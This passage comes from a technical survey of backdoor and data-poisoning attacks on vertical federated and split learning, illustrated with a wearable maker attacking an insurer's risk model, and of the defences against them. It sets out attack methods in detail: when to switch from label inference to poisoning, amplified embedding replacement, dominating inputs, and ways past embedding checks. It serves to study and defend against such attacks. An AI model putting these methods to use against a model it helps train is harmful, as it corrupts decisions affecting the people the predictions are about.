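| 50 | 79% | 60% | 62% | 63% |
| 60 | 85% | 78% | 71% | 72% |
| 70 | 80% | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| 80 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| 90 | 37% | 47% | 50% | 51% |

An attacker that switches at round 10 has 90 rounds for poisoning, but its labels are poor, so it puts many triggers on the wrong samples. Waiting until round 90 gives it much better labels but leaves the top model only ten rounds to learn the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 35% for a switch at round 10, 85% at round 60 and 37% at round 90. The round-60 switch also reduced main-task accuracy the most, to 77%, compared with 81% for the other two.

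Naseri and colleagues set the switch at the point where the joint model reached about 70% of the test accuracy it would have at convergence. A real attacker can't apply this rule. The wearable maker doesn't know the current accuracy, the final accuracy or how many rounds are left. Round 60 is a good choice in a run of 100 rounds but a poor one if the insurer stops at round 65. Training lengths also vary widely between studies. Zhao and colleagues train for 50 epochs by default, while Xuan and colleagues trained their image models for 200.

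The maker can still estimate how far training has progressed. If the parties agreed on a fixed number of epochs during negotiation, it knows when training should end, though the insurer could still stop early. Returned gradients tend to shrink as the model improves, so their average length gives a rough idea of progress. The maker could also set aside a few labelled examples and test its substitute classifier on them, but the estimate would be crude with the 40 images that Naseri and colleagues allowed for CIFAR-10.

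How precisely the attacker must time the switch depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, any switch between rounds 30 and 70 gave an ASR of at least 73%, so a guess near the middle would have worked. On Criteo, an advertising dataset and the only tabular one of the four, the ASR exceeded 70% only when the switch came at round 60 or 70. The insurer's data are probably more like Criteo's than like photographs.

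The experiment also makes the trade-off look stricter than it has to be, because an attacker can switch from inferring labels to poisoning gradually. It could start by poisoning data for the few customers whose labels it is most certain about, keep inferring labels for the others, and add them as its confidence grows. This would give the top model more time to learn the trigger, although the attacker would also send false data for more epochs.

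### Gradients fade while embeddings improve

Zhao and colleagues tracked how clearly gradients and embeddings cluster by class during training. Gradients were informative only early on, while embeddings were useless until the bottom model began to extract meaningful features.

The first finding fits the formula for the returned gradient, which shrinks as predictions improve. In the two-class example with an identity matrix, the same amount of noise does far more harm late in training:

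| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| Chance that noise puts the customer in the wrong group | practically zero | 39% |

The last row assumes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 along the direction that separates the classes. With that noise, an attacker that reads a single gradient late in training would do only slightly better than chance. In a deeper top model, other influences on the gradient can have the same effect as noise.

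The maker can store the early gradients and analyse them at any time, so it doesn't have to decide everything early. But it is hard to know which epochs to trust, because the speed of learning depends on things the maker doesn't control, such as how hard the task is.

VILLAIN overcomes the fading signal by sending false data, since a swapped embedding can cause a new mistake and a large gradient even when the model is well trained. The method works better once the model is fairly good, because correct embeddings do not reliably produce small gradients for comparison until then. The fading signal is therefore a bigger obstacle for an attacker that only observes gradients than for one that also sends false data.

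### A backdoor can disappear overnight

A planted backdoor may also have stopped working by the time training ends. Zhao and colleagues tracked the attack success rate (ASR) of BAEVFL, an attack designed for encrypted protocols, from epoch to epoch on the tabular dataset Vehicle. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs and was back at 100% two epochs later. Changing the random seed changed this pattern.

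If the 0% score is the class-averaged ASR that Zhao and colleagues normally report, the trigger was pushing samples away from the target class. A trigger with no effect should score about 33% on Vehicle's three classes, but at 0%, even true members of the target class ended up in another class. If the insurer had stopped training at that epoch, the wearable maker's signal would have harmed the applicants it was supposed to help.

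The insurer might keep the model from the last epoch or the one with the best accuracy on held-out customers. Neither choice depends on the trigger, so whether the kept model has a working backdoor is partly luck. The maker can't measure its ASR during training because it sees no predictions. After deployment the weights stay fixed, so whether the backdoor works shouldn't change until the insurer retrains. The maker could use a few test applicants to find out whether it works, if it can see the insurer's decisions.

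BAEVFL on Vehicle is one example, chosen to illustrate the problem, and other attacks may be steadier. Still, it is a reason for caution about any ASR taken from a single final epoch. In the switching experiment, the difference between 80% and 85% on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 35% and 85%, particularly because the other three datasets show the same rise and fall.

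### Honest in training, malicious at prediction

An attacker can avoid all these timing problems by not interfering with training. Liu, Lou and colleagues describe an attacker that is honest-but-curious until the model is deployed.

From its recorded embeddings and labelled examples, the attacker works out the average embedding of the target class, $\bar{e}_t$. When it wants to force a prediction, it sends

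$$\tilde{e}_1 = \alpha\,\bar{e}_t + \xi$$

in place of the real embedding. The amplification factor $\alpha$ makes up for the influence of the honest parties, and $\xi$ is random noise, drawn afresh for each use so that the insurer doesn't receive the same vector twice. The attacker can do this for any sample, or only for samples whose own embeddings suggest that they belong to a particular source class. (Liu, Lou and colleagues call these two versions "dirty-label" and "clean-label", but neither involves training labels.)

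A linear top model shows what the amplification does. Let $m$ be the margin by which the other parties' embeddings favour the target class $t$ over a rival class $c$. The total margin is

$$z_t - z_c = \alpha\,(w_t - w_c)\cdot \bar{e}_t + m .$$

Suppose the average embedding favours "low risk" by 1 and the medical records favour "high risk" by 2.5, so $m = -2.5$. If the attacker sends the embedding unscaled, the margin is $-1.5$ and the applicant is classified as high risk. Scaling the embedding by $\alpha = 3$ raises the margin to $+0.5$, so the applicant is classified as low risk. The embedding only has to favour "low risk" slightly, because the attacker can amplify it. If errors in the inferred labels make it favour "high risk" instead, amplification pushes the margin further towards "high risk".

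In experiments with four passive parties, or three for Criteo, the attacker knew one example of each class. Liu, Lou and colleagues compared their method with three attacks that plant triggers:

| Dataset | Embedding replacement | VILLAIN | BadVFL (Naseri et al.) | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
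| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Criteo | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The older attacks did poorly in this comparison. VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 with four parties was 7.9%, while Bai and colleagues had reported 98.57%. Label inference probably explains much of the gap. VILLAIN's own inference method had a precision of about 91% with four parties, but in the new experiments all four methods inferred only about 21% of the CIFAR-10 labels correctly, which suggests that they shared one inference procedure. The older attacks did far better with two parties. On MNIST, VILLAIN reached 98.7% and BadVFL (Naseri et al.) 94.9%, compared with 100% for embedding replacement.

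The Criteo row provides little evidence about any of the attacks. In the runs with planted triggers, the model recognised over 99% of the true target-class samples but was only about 77.5% accurate overall, so it may have been assigning nearly every sample to the target class, with or without a trigger.

The low rate of label inference is also hard to reconcile with the premise that embeddings form clear clusters by class. The attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the linear picture, in which a rough average is enough if it points partly towards the target. This might also explain why results varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

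The attack weakened slowly as the number of parties grew. On CINIC-10, the attack success rate fell from 94.3% with two passive parties to 77.9% with eight, 75.1% with sixteen and 54.3% with thirty-two. Pang and colleagues write that most real designs have two participants and none more than four, so the larger numbers are mainly of theoretical interest. The best amplification factor was usually slightly above the ratio of honest passive parties to attackers, which was three to one in the main experiments. Success typically fell when the factor exceeded twice that ratio.

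Longer training helped this attacker, as did anything else that made the bottom model better at telling classes apart. An attacker who plants a trigger needs enough training epochs before a deadline they don't know. In this attack, the maker and the insurer both want a well-trained model, and the maker can wait for one.

### Inputs that override everyone else's

Pang and colleagues also attack a finished model, but they alter the attacker's features. They look for a record $x_1^*$ that makes the other parties irrelevant. With $f$ as the joint model's score for the target class, the condition for two parties is

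$$\operatorname{Var}_{x_2}\!\big[f(x_1^*, x_2)\big] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $x_2$ ranges over the other party's usual data and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If the wearable maker found such a record, the insurer's model would return practically the same score whatever the healthcare centre reported. The condition alone only says that the score hardly moves. The attacker picks the class it wants when it searches for the record.

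This is more demanding than an ordinary adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool a trained model. An adversarial example might get one high-risk applicant classified as low-risk but fail as soon as the medical record changes. Pang and colleagues tested a stronger variant on MNIST, universal perturbations, where a single change fools the model on many images. These had a fooling rate of about 90%, but none of the resulting inputs passed a 95% threshold for dominating the other party, compared with 33.9% of those produced by the researchers' own method.

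One method for finding dominating inputs uses gradients and is meant as a practical attack. Another is fuzzing, a software-testing technique that tries large numbers of altered inputs and builds on the promising ones. Fuzzing found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours, but it needs every party's cooperation, so it is suited to auditing a system and an attacker could not run it in secret.

The practical attack still requires more than the wearable maker is likely to have. The attacker gives the other party a tiny set of realistic samples to use as its inputs while the attacker searches. In the system Pang and colleagues describe, a coordinator also returns each prediction to both parties, and the attacker holds the labels. The maker has no labels, and the insurer decides when to run predictions and may not share the results. Embedding replacement requires only a few labelled examples and control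 over the embeddings.

Pang and colleagues offer a motive that most backdoor papers lack. Partners in such systems are often paid for each prediction according to how much their data contributed, so a party whose input cancels out everyone else's collects most of the reward. A wearable maker with such a contract could cheat just for the fee, even if it had no interest in any particular applicant.

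### Whether these are backdoors

Embedding replacement looks like a backdoor in terms of the model's behavior, because the model predicts normally on ordinary embeddings but outputs the target class when given a special one. Liu, Lou and colleagues call it a backdoor on this basis and conclude that triggers are not essential to backdoor attacks in vertical federated learning. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues make poisoning the training process part of the attacker's goal, and Bai and colleagues define the goal as injecting a backdoor during training.

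The narrower usage is better because nearly every model counts as backdoored under the broad one. Liu, Lou and colleagues point out that their attacker leaves the model exactly as honest training would have made it. If that model contains a backdoor, so does the same model in a collaboration where nobody plans an attack.

A backdoor differs from a manipulated input in that its signal would not work if the attacker had trained honestly. VILLAIN's small shift of the embedding would probably do very little to an honestly trained model, so it is a backdoor. Embedding replacement and dominating inputs would work just as well on such a model, so they are manipulated inputs.

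The test also clarifies the gradient replacement attack of Liu, Yi and Chen. When the top model is trainable, their attacker sends manipulated embeddings only at prediction time, so the top model is never trained on the trigger and only the attacker's own bottom model learns it. An attacker with full control of its embeddings could, without using a trigger, send a vector that resembles the target class, so this attack is closer to embedding replacement than its name suggests.

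In some intermediate cases, the attacker interferes with training but does not fix a trigger or target class. Liu, Lou and colleagues also let their attacker cheat on its learning rate. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, with the honest parties at a rate of 0.01, the ASR was 50.6% when the attacker used the same rate and 98.0% when it used a rate of 1. In a separate experiment, adding one layer to the attacker's bottom model raised the ASR from 85.1% to 99.7%. Both changes made the joint model depend more on the attacker's embeddings, which would help with any target it chose later. Liu, Lou and colleagues class this attacker as malicious during training. Yet if the wearable maker argued for a larger bottom model during negotiation and the insurer agreed, the maker would get the same benefit without breaking any rule.

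Both kinds of attack can get an applicant a cheap policy, but the insurer needs to respond to them differently. If it discovers a planted backdoor, it can discard the model and train a new one without the poisoned samples. Retraining doesn't help against embedding replacement, because any new model of the same design will be about as exposed as long as the wearable maker still supplies one of the embeddings.

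### What checks on training miss

A defence that looks for poisoned samples will find none if the attacker trained honestly. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested three defences on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 85.1% without a defence. Anti-backdoor learning, which identifies suspicious training samples and makes the model unlearn them, reduced it only to 84.1%. Pruning suspicious neurons from the top model reduced it to 84.5%. Adding noise to the returned gradients reduced it further, to 77.5%, presumably because the noise made the bottom model slightly worse at separating the classes.

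An insurer that inspects training thoroughly but then trusts every embedding it receives is therefore protected against only one of the two kinds of attack. A clean result at the end of training is evidence that nobody planted a trigger, but the wearable maker could still send manipulated embeddings later.

If the attacker trains honestly and waits until deployment to act, the insurer has a complete record of this partner's genuine embeddings, which poisoning during training would have contaminated. Comparing the length of each new embedding with the longest one in that record cut the attack success rate (ASR) to under 1% on MNIST but only to 62.8% on CINIC-10.

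### Arriving late or leaving early

Most threat models assume a single attacker who is present throughout training and deployment. A criminal who breaks into the wearable maker's systems a year after deployment can't plant a trigger in the current model, because its training is over. The criminal also can't get the gradients returned during training unless the maker stored them.

The intruder can still replace embeddings. Liu, Lou and colleagues prefer embeddings from the final epoch, and anyone with the finished bottom model and the customers' activity records can compute very close approximations of those. The intruder also needs a labelled example of each class, which employees' own insurance policies might provide. An intruder with access only to the activity database must find a record that produces the right embedding, which is harder and closer to what Pang and colleagues attempt.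 If the insurer retrains the model every year, an intruder who stays unnoticed can plant a trigger during the next retraining.

This considerably widens the set of plausible attackers. Vetting the wearable maker before signing the contract can reveal something about its management, but not who will be in its network later.

The opposite case is a maker that poisons the training and then leaves, perhaps because its contract ends. This would work in horizontal federated learning, since every copy of the finished model carries the backdoor. In the split vertical setting, the insurer typically has to rebuild the system, and a new top model trained without the maker's embeddings has no input that could carry the trigger. The same is true of an imitation model that uses only the insurer's own application forms.

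The backdoor could survive if somebody else takes over the maker's role with the same bottom model, for example by buying its wearables business. A trigger that the maker added to the embedding would then go unused, because the new owner has no reason to send it. But if the trigger is in the features and consists of a certain pattern of activity, a customer who knows the pattern could perform it while wearing the device, and the new owner would pass it on without knowing. An attacker that expects to leave would therefore want a trigger that people can create themselves, even if an embedding trigger would be more reliable until then.

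## What the active party can observe and do in response

If the wearable maker hides a trigger in a customer's activity data, the insurer can see only the trigger's effect on the embedding. But the insurer can store every passive party's embeddings, along with the true labels and the model's predictions from training.

Zhao and colleagues allow the defender to change or discard embeddings before they reach the top model, change the gradients it returns, and modify the top model, even after training. The defender does not control the bottom models, and in *FILTER*, Hu, Chen and Wang consider this lack of control over the whole model a particular obstacle to defence.

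Zhao and colleagues prefer defences that reduce a backdoor's effect over those that only detect it, because cutting off a suspected party would mean rebuilding the system. Detection still has some value, since an insurer that distrusts the embedding for one application could pass that application to a human underwriter.

### Clean data and other prior knowledge

Some defences require information that the protocol does not provide, such as clean reference embeddings, which the defender knows to be honest, or facts about the attack, such as the number of attackers or the target class. Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption that a defender has either kind of information. They conclude that the four defences for vertical federated learning that they examined are all impractical, because each relies, at least implicitly, on clean reference embeddings.

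Clean embeddings are harder to get than clean labels. The insurer can check a past customer's risk class against its own files, but it can't check whether the maker sent a clean embedding. To trust old embeddings, it would have to know that the maker was honest when it sent them, for example because an intruder broke into the maker's systems on a known later date. A defence that only needs most of the stored embeddings to be clean is much easier to justify, at least if attackers poison 1% of the data, as in many published attacks.

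### Stealth as the insurer would measure it

Attack papers tend to define stealth by their own standards. BackSplitVFL keeps its trigger within the largest values that occur in clean embeddings. But the largest value among thousands of customers is already very unusual, and Zhao and colleagues found that a cut-off at the 99th percentile easily catches these triggers. VILLAIN scales its trigger to the normal variation of the embedding, but the sum of trigger and embedding can still fall outside the usual range.

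Some researchers argue that stealth should depend on what the defender knows and should be measured on the embeddings, which both parties can see. A normal-looking activity record doesn't make an attack stealthy if the record's embedding stands out.

Their own score uses the largest absolute entry of an embedding:

$$r = \max_j |e_{1,j}| , \qquad S = \min\big(1,\; 2\,(1 - F(r))\big) ,$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of the same party's clean training embeddings whose largest entry is no greater than $r$. An embedding at or below the median gets a score of 1. If its largest entry exceeds that of 75% of the clean embeddings, the score is 0.5, and if it exceeds 99% of them, the score is 0.02. A low score is suspicious.

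The score has two versions. The "oracle" version compares an embedding only with others of the same true class, so the insurer can use it on training data, where labels are known. The label-free version compares an embedding with those of all classes, so it works for new applicants, who have no label yet. Across attacks, the two versions gave very similar results, with a correlation of up to 0.98.

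Zhao and colleagues use the ROC-AUC to measure how well the score separates manipulated embeddings from honest ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated embedding looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across the nine attacks in the benchmark, the ROC-AUC was close to 1.0 for those with a high ASR and about 0.6 to 0.7 for those with an ASR below 20%, so no attack was both successful and hard to detect.

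A high ROC-AUC helps the insurer, but most alarms can still be false if triggers are rare. Suppose the insurer flags all scores of 0.02 or less, a threshold chosen to include 1% of honest embeddings. If 10 of 10,000 applications carry a trigger and the insurer catches all 10, it also flags about 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct. Human underwriters could probably review all 110 flagged applications, but a single alarm would be weak evidence against the maker.

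The formula also requires clean training embeddings, which Zhao and colleagues say a defender shouldn't assume it has. Lacking them matters little at low poisoning rates. If 1% of the stored embeddings carry a trigger and these all have larger entries than any honest embedding, a new triggered embedding still ranks in the top 1% and scores at most 0.02. The class-specific version is more sensitive. With ten equally common classes, the same poisoned samples make up 10% of the target class, so the score could reach 0.2.

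### Interfering with the gradients

The insurer can try to stop an attack before the maker has worked out any labels. It can add random noise to the returned gradients or prune them by setting their small entries to zero. Neither method requires clean data or any knowledge of the attacker, but the honest parties have to learn from the same altered gradients. *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues) attributes the resulting loss of accuracy to such methods disturbing all the training data indiscriminately.

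DP-SGD limits the size of gradients and adds noise to them. In tests on the image-and-text dataset NUS-WIDE, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of one attack, which exchanges embeddings and gradients between poisoned samples and samples of the target class, from 95.88% to 2.75%, but accuracy also fell from 87.10% to 73.93%. VILLAIN's ASR stayed at 99.99%, possibly because its swapped embeddings produce large gradients, which are harder to hide in noise.

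The insurer also has to choose how much noise to add to the gradients. Gradients differ in size between datasets, so the same amount may be too little to stop the attack in one system and enough to ruin the model's accuracy in another.

### Filtering the training data

A filter removes suspicious training samples but keeps all the parties. For example, the insurer drops some customers' records from its training data, but the wearable maker stays in the system.

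Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, filter the combined embeddings in each round of training.

1. The server compresses the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together.
2. It expands the result to the original number of dimensions with a non-linear transformation, which is meant to magnify small differences.
3. It takes the median of each coordinate and finds the smallest radius around this central point that takes in half of the embeddings.
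4. It enlarges the radius, by more if the embeddings vary little, and trains only on what lies inside.

The method assumes that most of the training data is clean and that poisoned embeddings lie further from the centre than clean ones. In a test with four parties, one of them malicious, and 1% of the embeddings poisoned, it lowered VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 6%. Accuracy was 85%, compared with 84% without a defence.

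All four datasets in these experiments contain images, and their classes are about equally common. If 80% of the insurer's customers are low risk, the central point will probably lie among them, and the filter might discard honest high-risk customers because they are far from it. The model would then get worse at recognising high-risk customers, the people the insurer most wants to identify.

Comparing each embedding only with others of its class avoids this problem. Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGuard-SL*, do so with the server's labels. For each class $c$, they compute a prototype $p_c$, the median of the class's embeddings in every coordinate. They then describe each sample by its cosine similarity to all the prototypes:

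$$v_i = \big(\cos(e_i, p_1), \dots, \cos(e_i, p_C)\big) .$$

Honest low-risk customers should have similar profiles, for instance close to the low-risk prototype and far from the high-risk one. The server measures how far each profile $v_i$ is from the median profile of its class and discards the samples in each class that are farthest from it.

At the default threshold, the server discards about half of each class, namely the samples that deviate most, whether or not anybody has attacked. In a class of 99 customers, it discards 49. Yet Shui and colleagues report that accuracy was at least as high as without a defence in all nine of their tests, while the ASR fell from around 90% or more to between 3% and 8%. It is surprising that a model loses no accuracy when about half of its training data goes unused, so this result needs independent confirmation.

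Shui and colleagues also show plots in which poisoned and honest embeddings overlap heavily before the transformation. This can be consistent with the finding of Zhao and colleagues that effective attacks stand out, because the plots show the combined embeddings of all parties, whereas the score of Zhao and colleagues uses one party's largest entry. An attack may therefore be well hidden in the plots and still be obvious from the score.

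### Repairing the trained model

UBD, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, begins after training. It uses the stored training embeddings and a clean validation set, for which they randomly set aside 5% of the training data. For each class in turn, the server takes the training samples that the model classifies correctly and sorts their embeddings into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as possibly poisoned. The difference between this cluster's average embedding and the average of the clean samples of the class is an estimate of the trigger:

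$$\hat\delta = \text{mean(smaller cluster)} - \text{mean(clean samples of the class)} .$$

The server adds $\hat\delta$ to clean samples of the other classes and counts how many the model now assigns to the class in question. It takes the class with the highest count to be the attacker's target, then retrains the top model to classify samples correctly even when this estimated trigger is present. The bottom models don't change, so the passive parties don't have to cooperate.

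With two parties, UBD reduced VILLAIN's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.82% to 1.35% and hardly affected accuracy. On CINIC-10, it reduced the ASR from 99.93% to 5.74% and accuracy from 75.16% to 71.68%. The clustering barely worked on CINIC-10, flagging 53% of the poisoned samples and 44% of the clean ones, so the retraining may work with a rough estimate of the trigger.

Chen and colleagues justify assuming a clean validation set on the grounds that anyone who trains a model has to validate it. Validation requires correct labels, but UBD also needs honest embeddings. The method assumes a single target class too, so it would leave other triggers in place if the attacker had planted several.

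### Checking each prediction

The active party can't rely on repairing the top model or filtering its training data to stop a party that trains honestly and sends false embeddings only at prediction time. Liu, Lou and colleagues note that existing defences mainly target the training phase. In principle, checks at prediction time can catch this party too.

One such check uses the fact that the parties describe the same person. During training, the maker puts its trigger on low-risk customers, so it arrives together with medical embeddings typical of low-risk customers. At prediction time, the maker uses the trigger for high-risk applicants, and it arrives with medical embeddings that it rarely or never accompanied before. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, look for this mismatch. After training, the server trains a second network, a masked autoencoder, to predict one party's embedding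 from another's. For each pair of parties, it computes

$$s_{j \to i} = \lVert \hat{e}_{j \to i} - e_i \rVert_2 ,$$

where $\hat{e}_{j\to i}$ is the embedding that party $j$'s data would lead one to expect from party $i$. If $s_{j \to i}$ is far above its average in training (usually by two standard deviations), party $j$'s data count as a vote against party $i$. The server removes an embedding if the votes against it exceed half the number of parties, and then reconstructs the whole set from the remaining embeddings.

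Suppose the insurer also contributes its application forms, so that there are three parties. A false activity embedding conflicts with both the forms and the medical records, so it gets two votes against it and is removed. The medical embedding conflicts only with the false one, so it stays.

Without the insurer's forms there are only two parties, so the mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which party is responsible. Under the voting rule, an embedding would need more than one vote but could get at most one. Cho and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the parties are attackers, and one attacker out of two is exactly half. An active party with its own features is therefore much better placed to use this defence.

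Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced the ASR from 84.4% to 7.57% on average. In their tests with a single attacker, it lowered accuracy by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, depending on the dataset. VFLIP did less well in later papers, which used it as a baseline for their own defences. The following three tests all use VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, with one attacker among four parties.

| Who ran the test | ASR without defence | ASR with VFLIP | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with VFLIP |
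|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 87% | 3% | 77% | 75% |
| Dou and colleagues | 76% | 17% | 84% | 76% |
| Shui and colleagues | 92% | 35% | 80% | 65% |

These results could all be correct, because the tests used different networks and poisoning rates. But so far, only the people who proposed the newer defences have tested them, as with VFLIP in the first row.

VFLMonitor also compares parties. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses the $k$ most likely classes for each party. The choice of $k$ strongly affects how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The right value depends on the dataset, and the insurer has no known attacks to tune it on. Honest parties may also disagree. In the earlier example of exercise and heart conditions, neither party's data alone predict the risk class, so a disagreement between them would not be evidence of an attack.

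Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, look instead at how the model responds to a sample. Their method, GBD, calculates class activation probability and class activation contribution to estimate how likely a sample is to carry a trigger. It relies on the close link between triggered samples and the target label, and on the model responding differently to clean and triggered samples. They report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data.

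### How the defences did under common conditions

Zhao and colleagues tested eight defences against all nine attacks in BVBench and averaged the results over attacks and target classes. The eight did not include SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL. The table shows results for two tabular datasets, KUHAR with 18 classes and Vehicle with three. Utility recovery (UR) is the defended model's macro-F1 on triggered samples, measured against their true labels.

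| Defence | KUHAR: MTA | ASR | UR | Vehicle: MTA | ASR | UR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.81% | 20.48% | 27.20% | 83.70% | 73.68% | 35.66% |
| VFLIP | 0.31% | 6.18% | 0.32% | 22.44% | 33.62% | 21.30% |
| VFLMonitor | 26.17% | 7.11% | 16.18% | 62.52% | 29.03% | 31.79% |
| UBD | 50.58% | 21.50% | 28.45% | 83.13% | 72.05% | 31.56% |
| GBD | 59.98% | 15.23% | 26.01% | 81.10% | 37.61% | 32.06% |
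| Gradient pruning | 58.87% | 20.11% | 27.32% | 84.69% | 67.31% | 39.68% |
| Gradient noise | 40.94% | 15.68% | 22.16% | 82.71% | 57.22% | 53.69% |
| Embedding normalisation | 57.53% | 13.58% | 37.15% | 84.66% | 73.75% | 42.50% |
| Embedding dropout | 26.96% | 17.17% | 17.92% | 84.57% | 75.41% | 41.99% |

Under the benchmark's definition, a trigger with no effect has an attack success rate (ASR) of about 5.6% on KUHAR and 33.3% on Vehicle. VFLIP therefore removed nearly all of the triggers' effect on both datasets. On KUHAR, it cut the ASR from 20.48% to 6.18% but left a main task accuracy (MTA) of 0.31%, far worse than random guessing.

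VFLIP's results on NUS-WIDE, which has two classes in this benchmark, suggest that the model predicted the same class for every sample. The ASR was 50.00%, and MTA and UR were both 41.94%. A model with constant predictions would produce this pattern, because triggers would not affect it and its ASR, averaged over the two possible targets, would be exactly 50%. Such a model would resist backdoors but be useless as a classifier. The KUHAR results are close to the same pattern.

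VFLIP may not be the only cause of this. KUHAR and Vehicle each have only two parties, which is outside the conditions Cho and colleagues set, though NUS-WIDE has five. Zhao and colleagues also reused settings chosen for CIFAR-10 on all the other datasets, arguing that a defender can't tune them in practice. The insurer indeed can't tune for ASR, which it can't measure without knowing the trigger, but it can tune for accuracy because it has labelled test customers. It would notice an MTA of 0.31% at once and would change the settings or switch the defence off. The benchmark shows that VFLIP fails without tuning, but it doesn't test how well VFLIP would do after an insurer had adjusted it to keep the model usable.

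GBD offered the best compromise on Vehicle, where it lowered the ASR from 73.68% to 37.61%, close to the level expected from a trigger with no effect, and reduced MTA by less than three points. On KUHAR it kept most of the MTA but left an ASR of 15.23%. UBD barely changed the ASR on either dataset, in sharp contrast to the results in its own paper, possibly in part because many of the attacks in the benchmark differ from the two that Chen and colleagues tested it on.

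Averages also hide differences between classes. On Satellite, VFLIP brought the ASR below 10% for three of the four possible target classes but made attacks targeting the most common class more successful. For the insurer, the most common class would be low-risk, which is the wearable maker's target.

### Getting the right answer back

A defence can lower the ASR without giving the insurer correct predictions. If a high-risk applicant's trigger would normally produce "low risk" and the defence changes the result to "medium risk", the attack counts as a failure and the ASR falls, but the insurer still misprices the policy. UR measures whether the defence restores the right class. Ideally, it would equal the MTA.

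On Vehicle, VFLMonitor more than halved the ASR, but its UR was 31.79%, lower than the 35.66% with no defence. The undefended UR isn't zero because some triggers fail and some applicants actually belong to the target class. GBD and UBD also had lower URs than the undefended model. Gradient noise had the highest UR, 53.69%, but left a much higher ASR than VFLMonitor, so an insurer that compared defences only by ASR would choose the wrong one.

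Zhao and colleagues say that all the methods that claim to recover predictions fail badly at it. Their figures mostly support this, except on NUS-WIDE, where VFLMonitor reached a UR of 73.24%, not far below its MTA of 76.74%, and gradient noise came similarly close. Recovery is easier on NUS-WIDE because it has only two classes, so a model that stops predicting the wrong one must predict the right one.

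Any defence is also limited in what it can restore. If the maker adds a trigger to its real embedding, the insurer still receives the real information and may be able to subtract the trigger. If the maker replaces the embedding, the insurer never receives the real information and has to rely on the other parties' data. Those data may be enough when the medical records largely determine the risk class, but they would not be enough in the heart example.

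### Whether the attacker should know the defence

Defences look stronger against an attacker who doesn't know about them. Many of these defences are public, and the parties negotiate the system's design before training, so the wearable maker could easily learn or guess which one the insurer uses. A defence that alters the gradients also leaves traces in what the maker receives.

The maker doesn't see the labels, the healthcare centre's embeddings or the thresholds the insurer has set, so it is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence algorithm but not the insurer's private data. On this assumption, VFLIP and ProtoGuard-SL have an advantage over a check on the size of one party's embeddings, because they use information the maker lacks.

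Two of the papers tested an attacker who knew the defence. Cho and colleagues designed an attack against VFLIP that raised the ASR only slightly and became much weaker against a system with no defence. Dou and colleagues designed one against SecureSplit, which reduced the attack's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 8%. These tests are more demanding than running existing attacks, but both teams designed the attack on their own defence and may not have found the best one. The papers by Chen and colleagues and by Shui and colleagues report results only for existing attacks.

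How much the attacker should know also depends on the claim. Anyone claiming that a defence works should assume an informed attacker, because a defence that relies on secrecy could fail once the secret is out. To support a claim that an attack is practical, researchers should show that it works without inside knowledge of the insurer's settings and test it against at least a simple check on the embeddings, since the insurer can run one with almost no effort.

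## Attacks by the active party and by several parties together

If the insurer were the attacker, it could skip most of the steps the wearable maker needs. It could copy the stored embeddings of some high-risk customers, add a fixed pattern to the copies, label them "low" and train the top model on them. Since the insurer runs the top model and receives every embedding, it could also test the backdoor before using it.

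The insurer's motive for an attack is much less clear. It issues the predictions, so it can already put any applicant in the low-risk class without changing the model. A trigger that did the same would mostly make the insurer sell policies too cheaply. Zhao and colleagues make the active party responsible for defence because it runs the system and produces the predictions, and all nine attacks in their benchmark come from passive parties.

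A backdoor could still benefit the active party if other people rely on the predictions and can't check them. A reinsurer might take on part of the risk at a price based on the model's risk classes. A regulator might test the model for discrimination, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass the test and still reject selected applicants later. The attacker could also be a single employee with access to the training code who wants cheap policies for friends, in which case the active party is also a victim. Changing the friends' risk class by hand might leave a trace in the insurer's records, whereas a trigger would make the model itself output "low".

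The passive parties could do little about any of this. The wearable maker can't inspect the top model, and it doesn't have the labels, so it can't tell whether the insurer is training on the true ones.

### Malicious servers in ordinary split learning

Several papers study backdoors planted by a server, but mostly in ordinary split learning, where a client runs the first layers of a network on its own data and a server runs the rest, usually because the client lacks computing power. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) divides split learning into horizontal and vertical forms, as with federated learning.

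Suppose a few small hospitals hire a computing company to help train a classifier for X-rays. The hospitals want the predictions and the company only provides a service, so the hospitals are the obvious victims if the company is malicious. The company's attack would be harder than the insurer's, because it wants a mark on the X-ray itself to act as the trigger but can't see the X-rays or edit the hospitals' layers. It can influence those layers only through the gradients its server returns.

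Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, gave the server a lot to work with. It has the labels, knows the design of the clients' layers, and owns a dataset as large as a client's from the same distribution. In their first attack, the server secretly runs a surrogate client on poisoned data and trains on a weighted loss:

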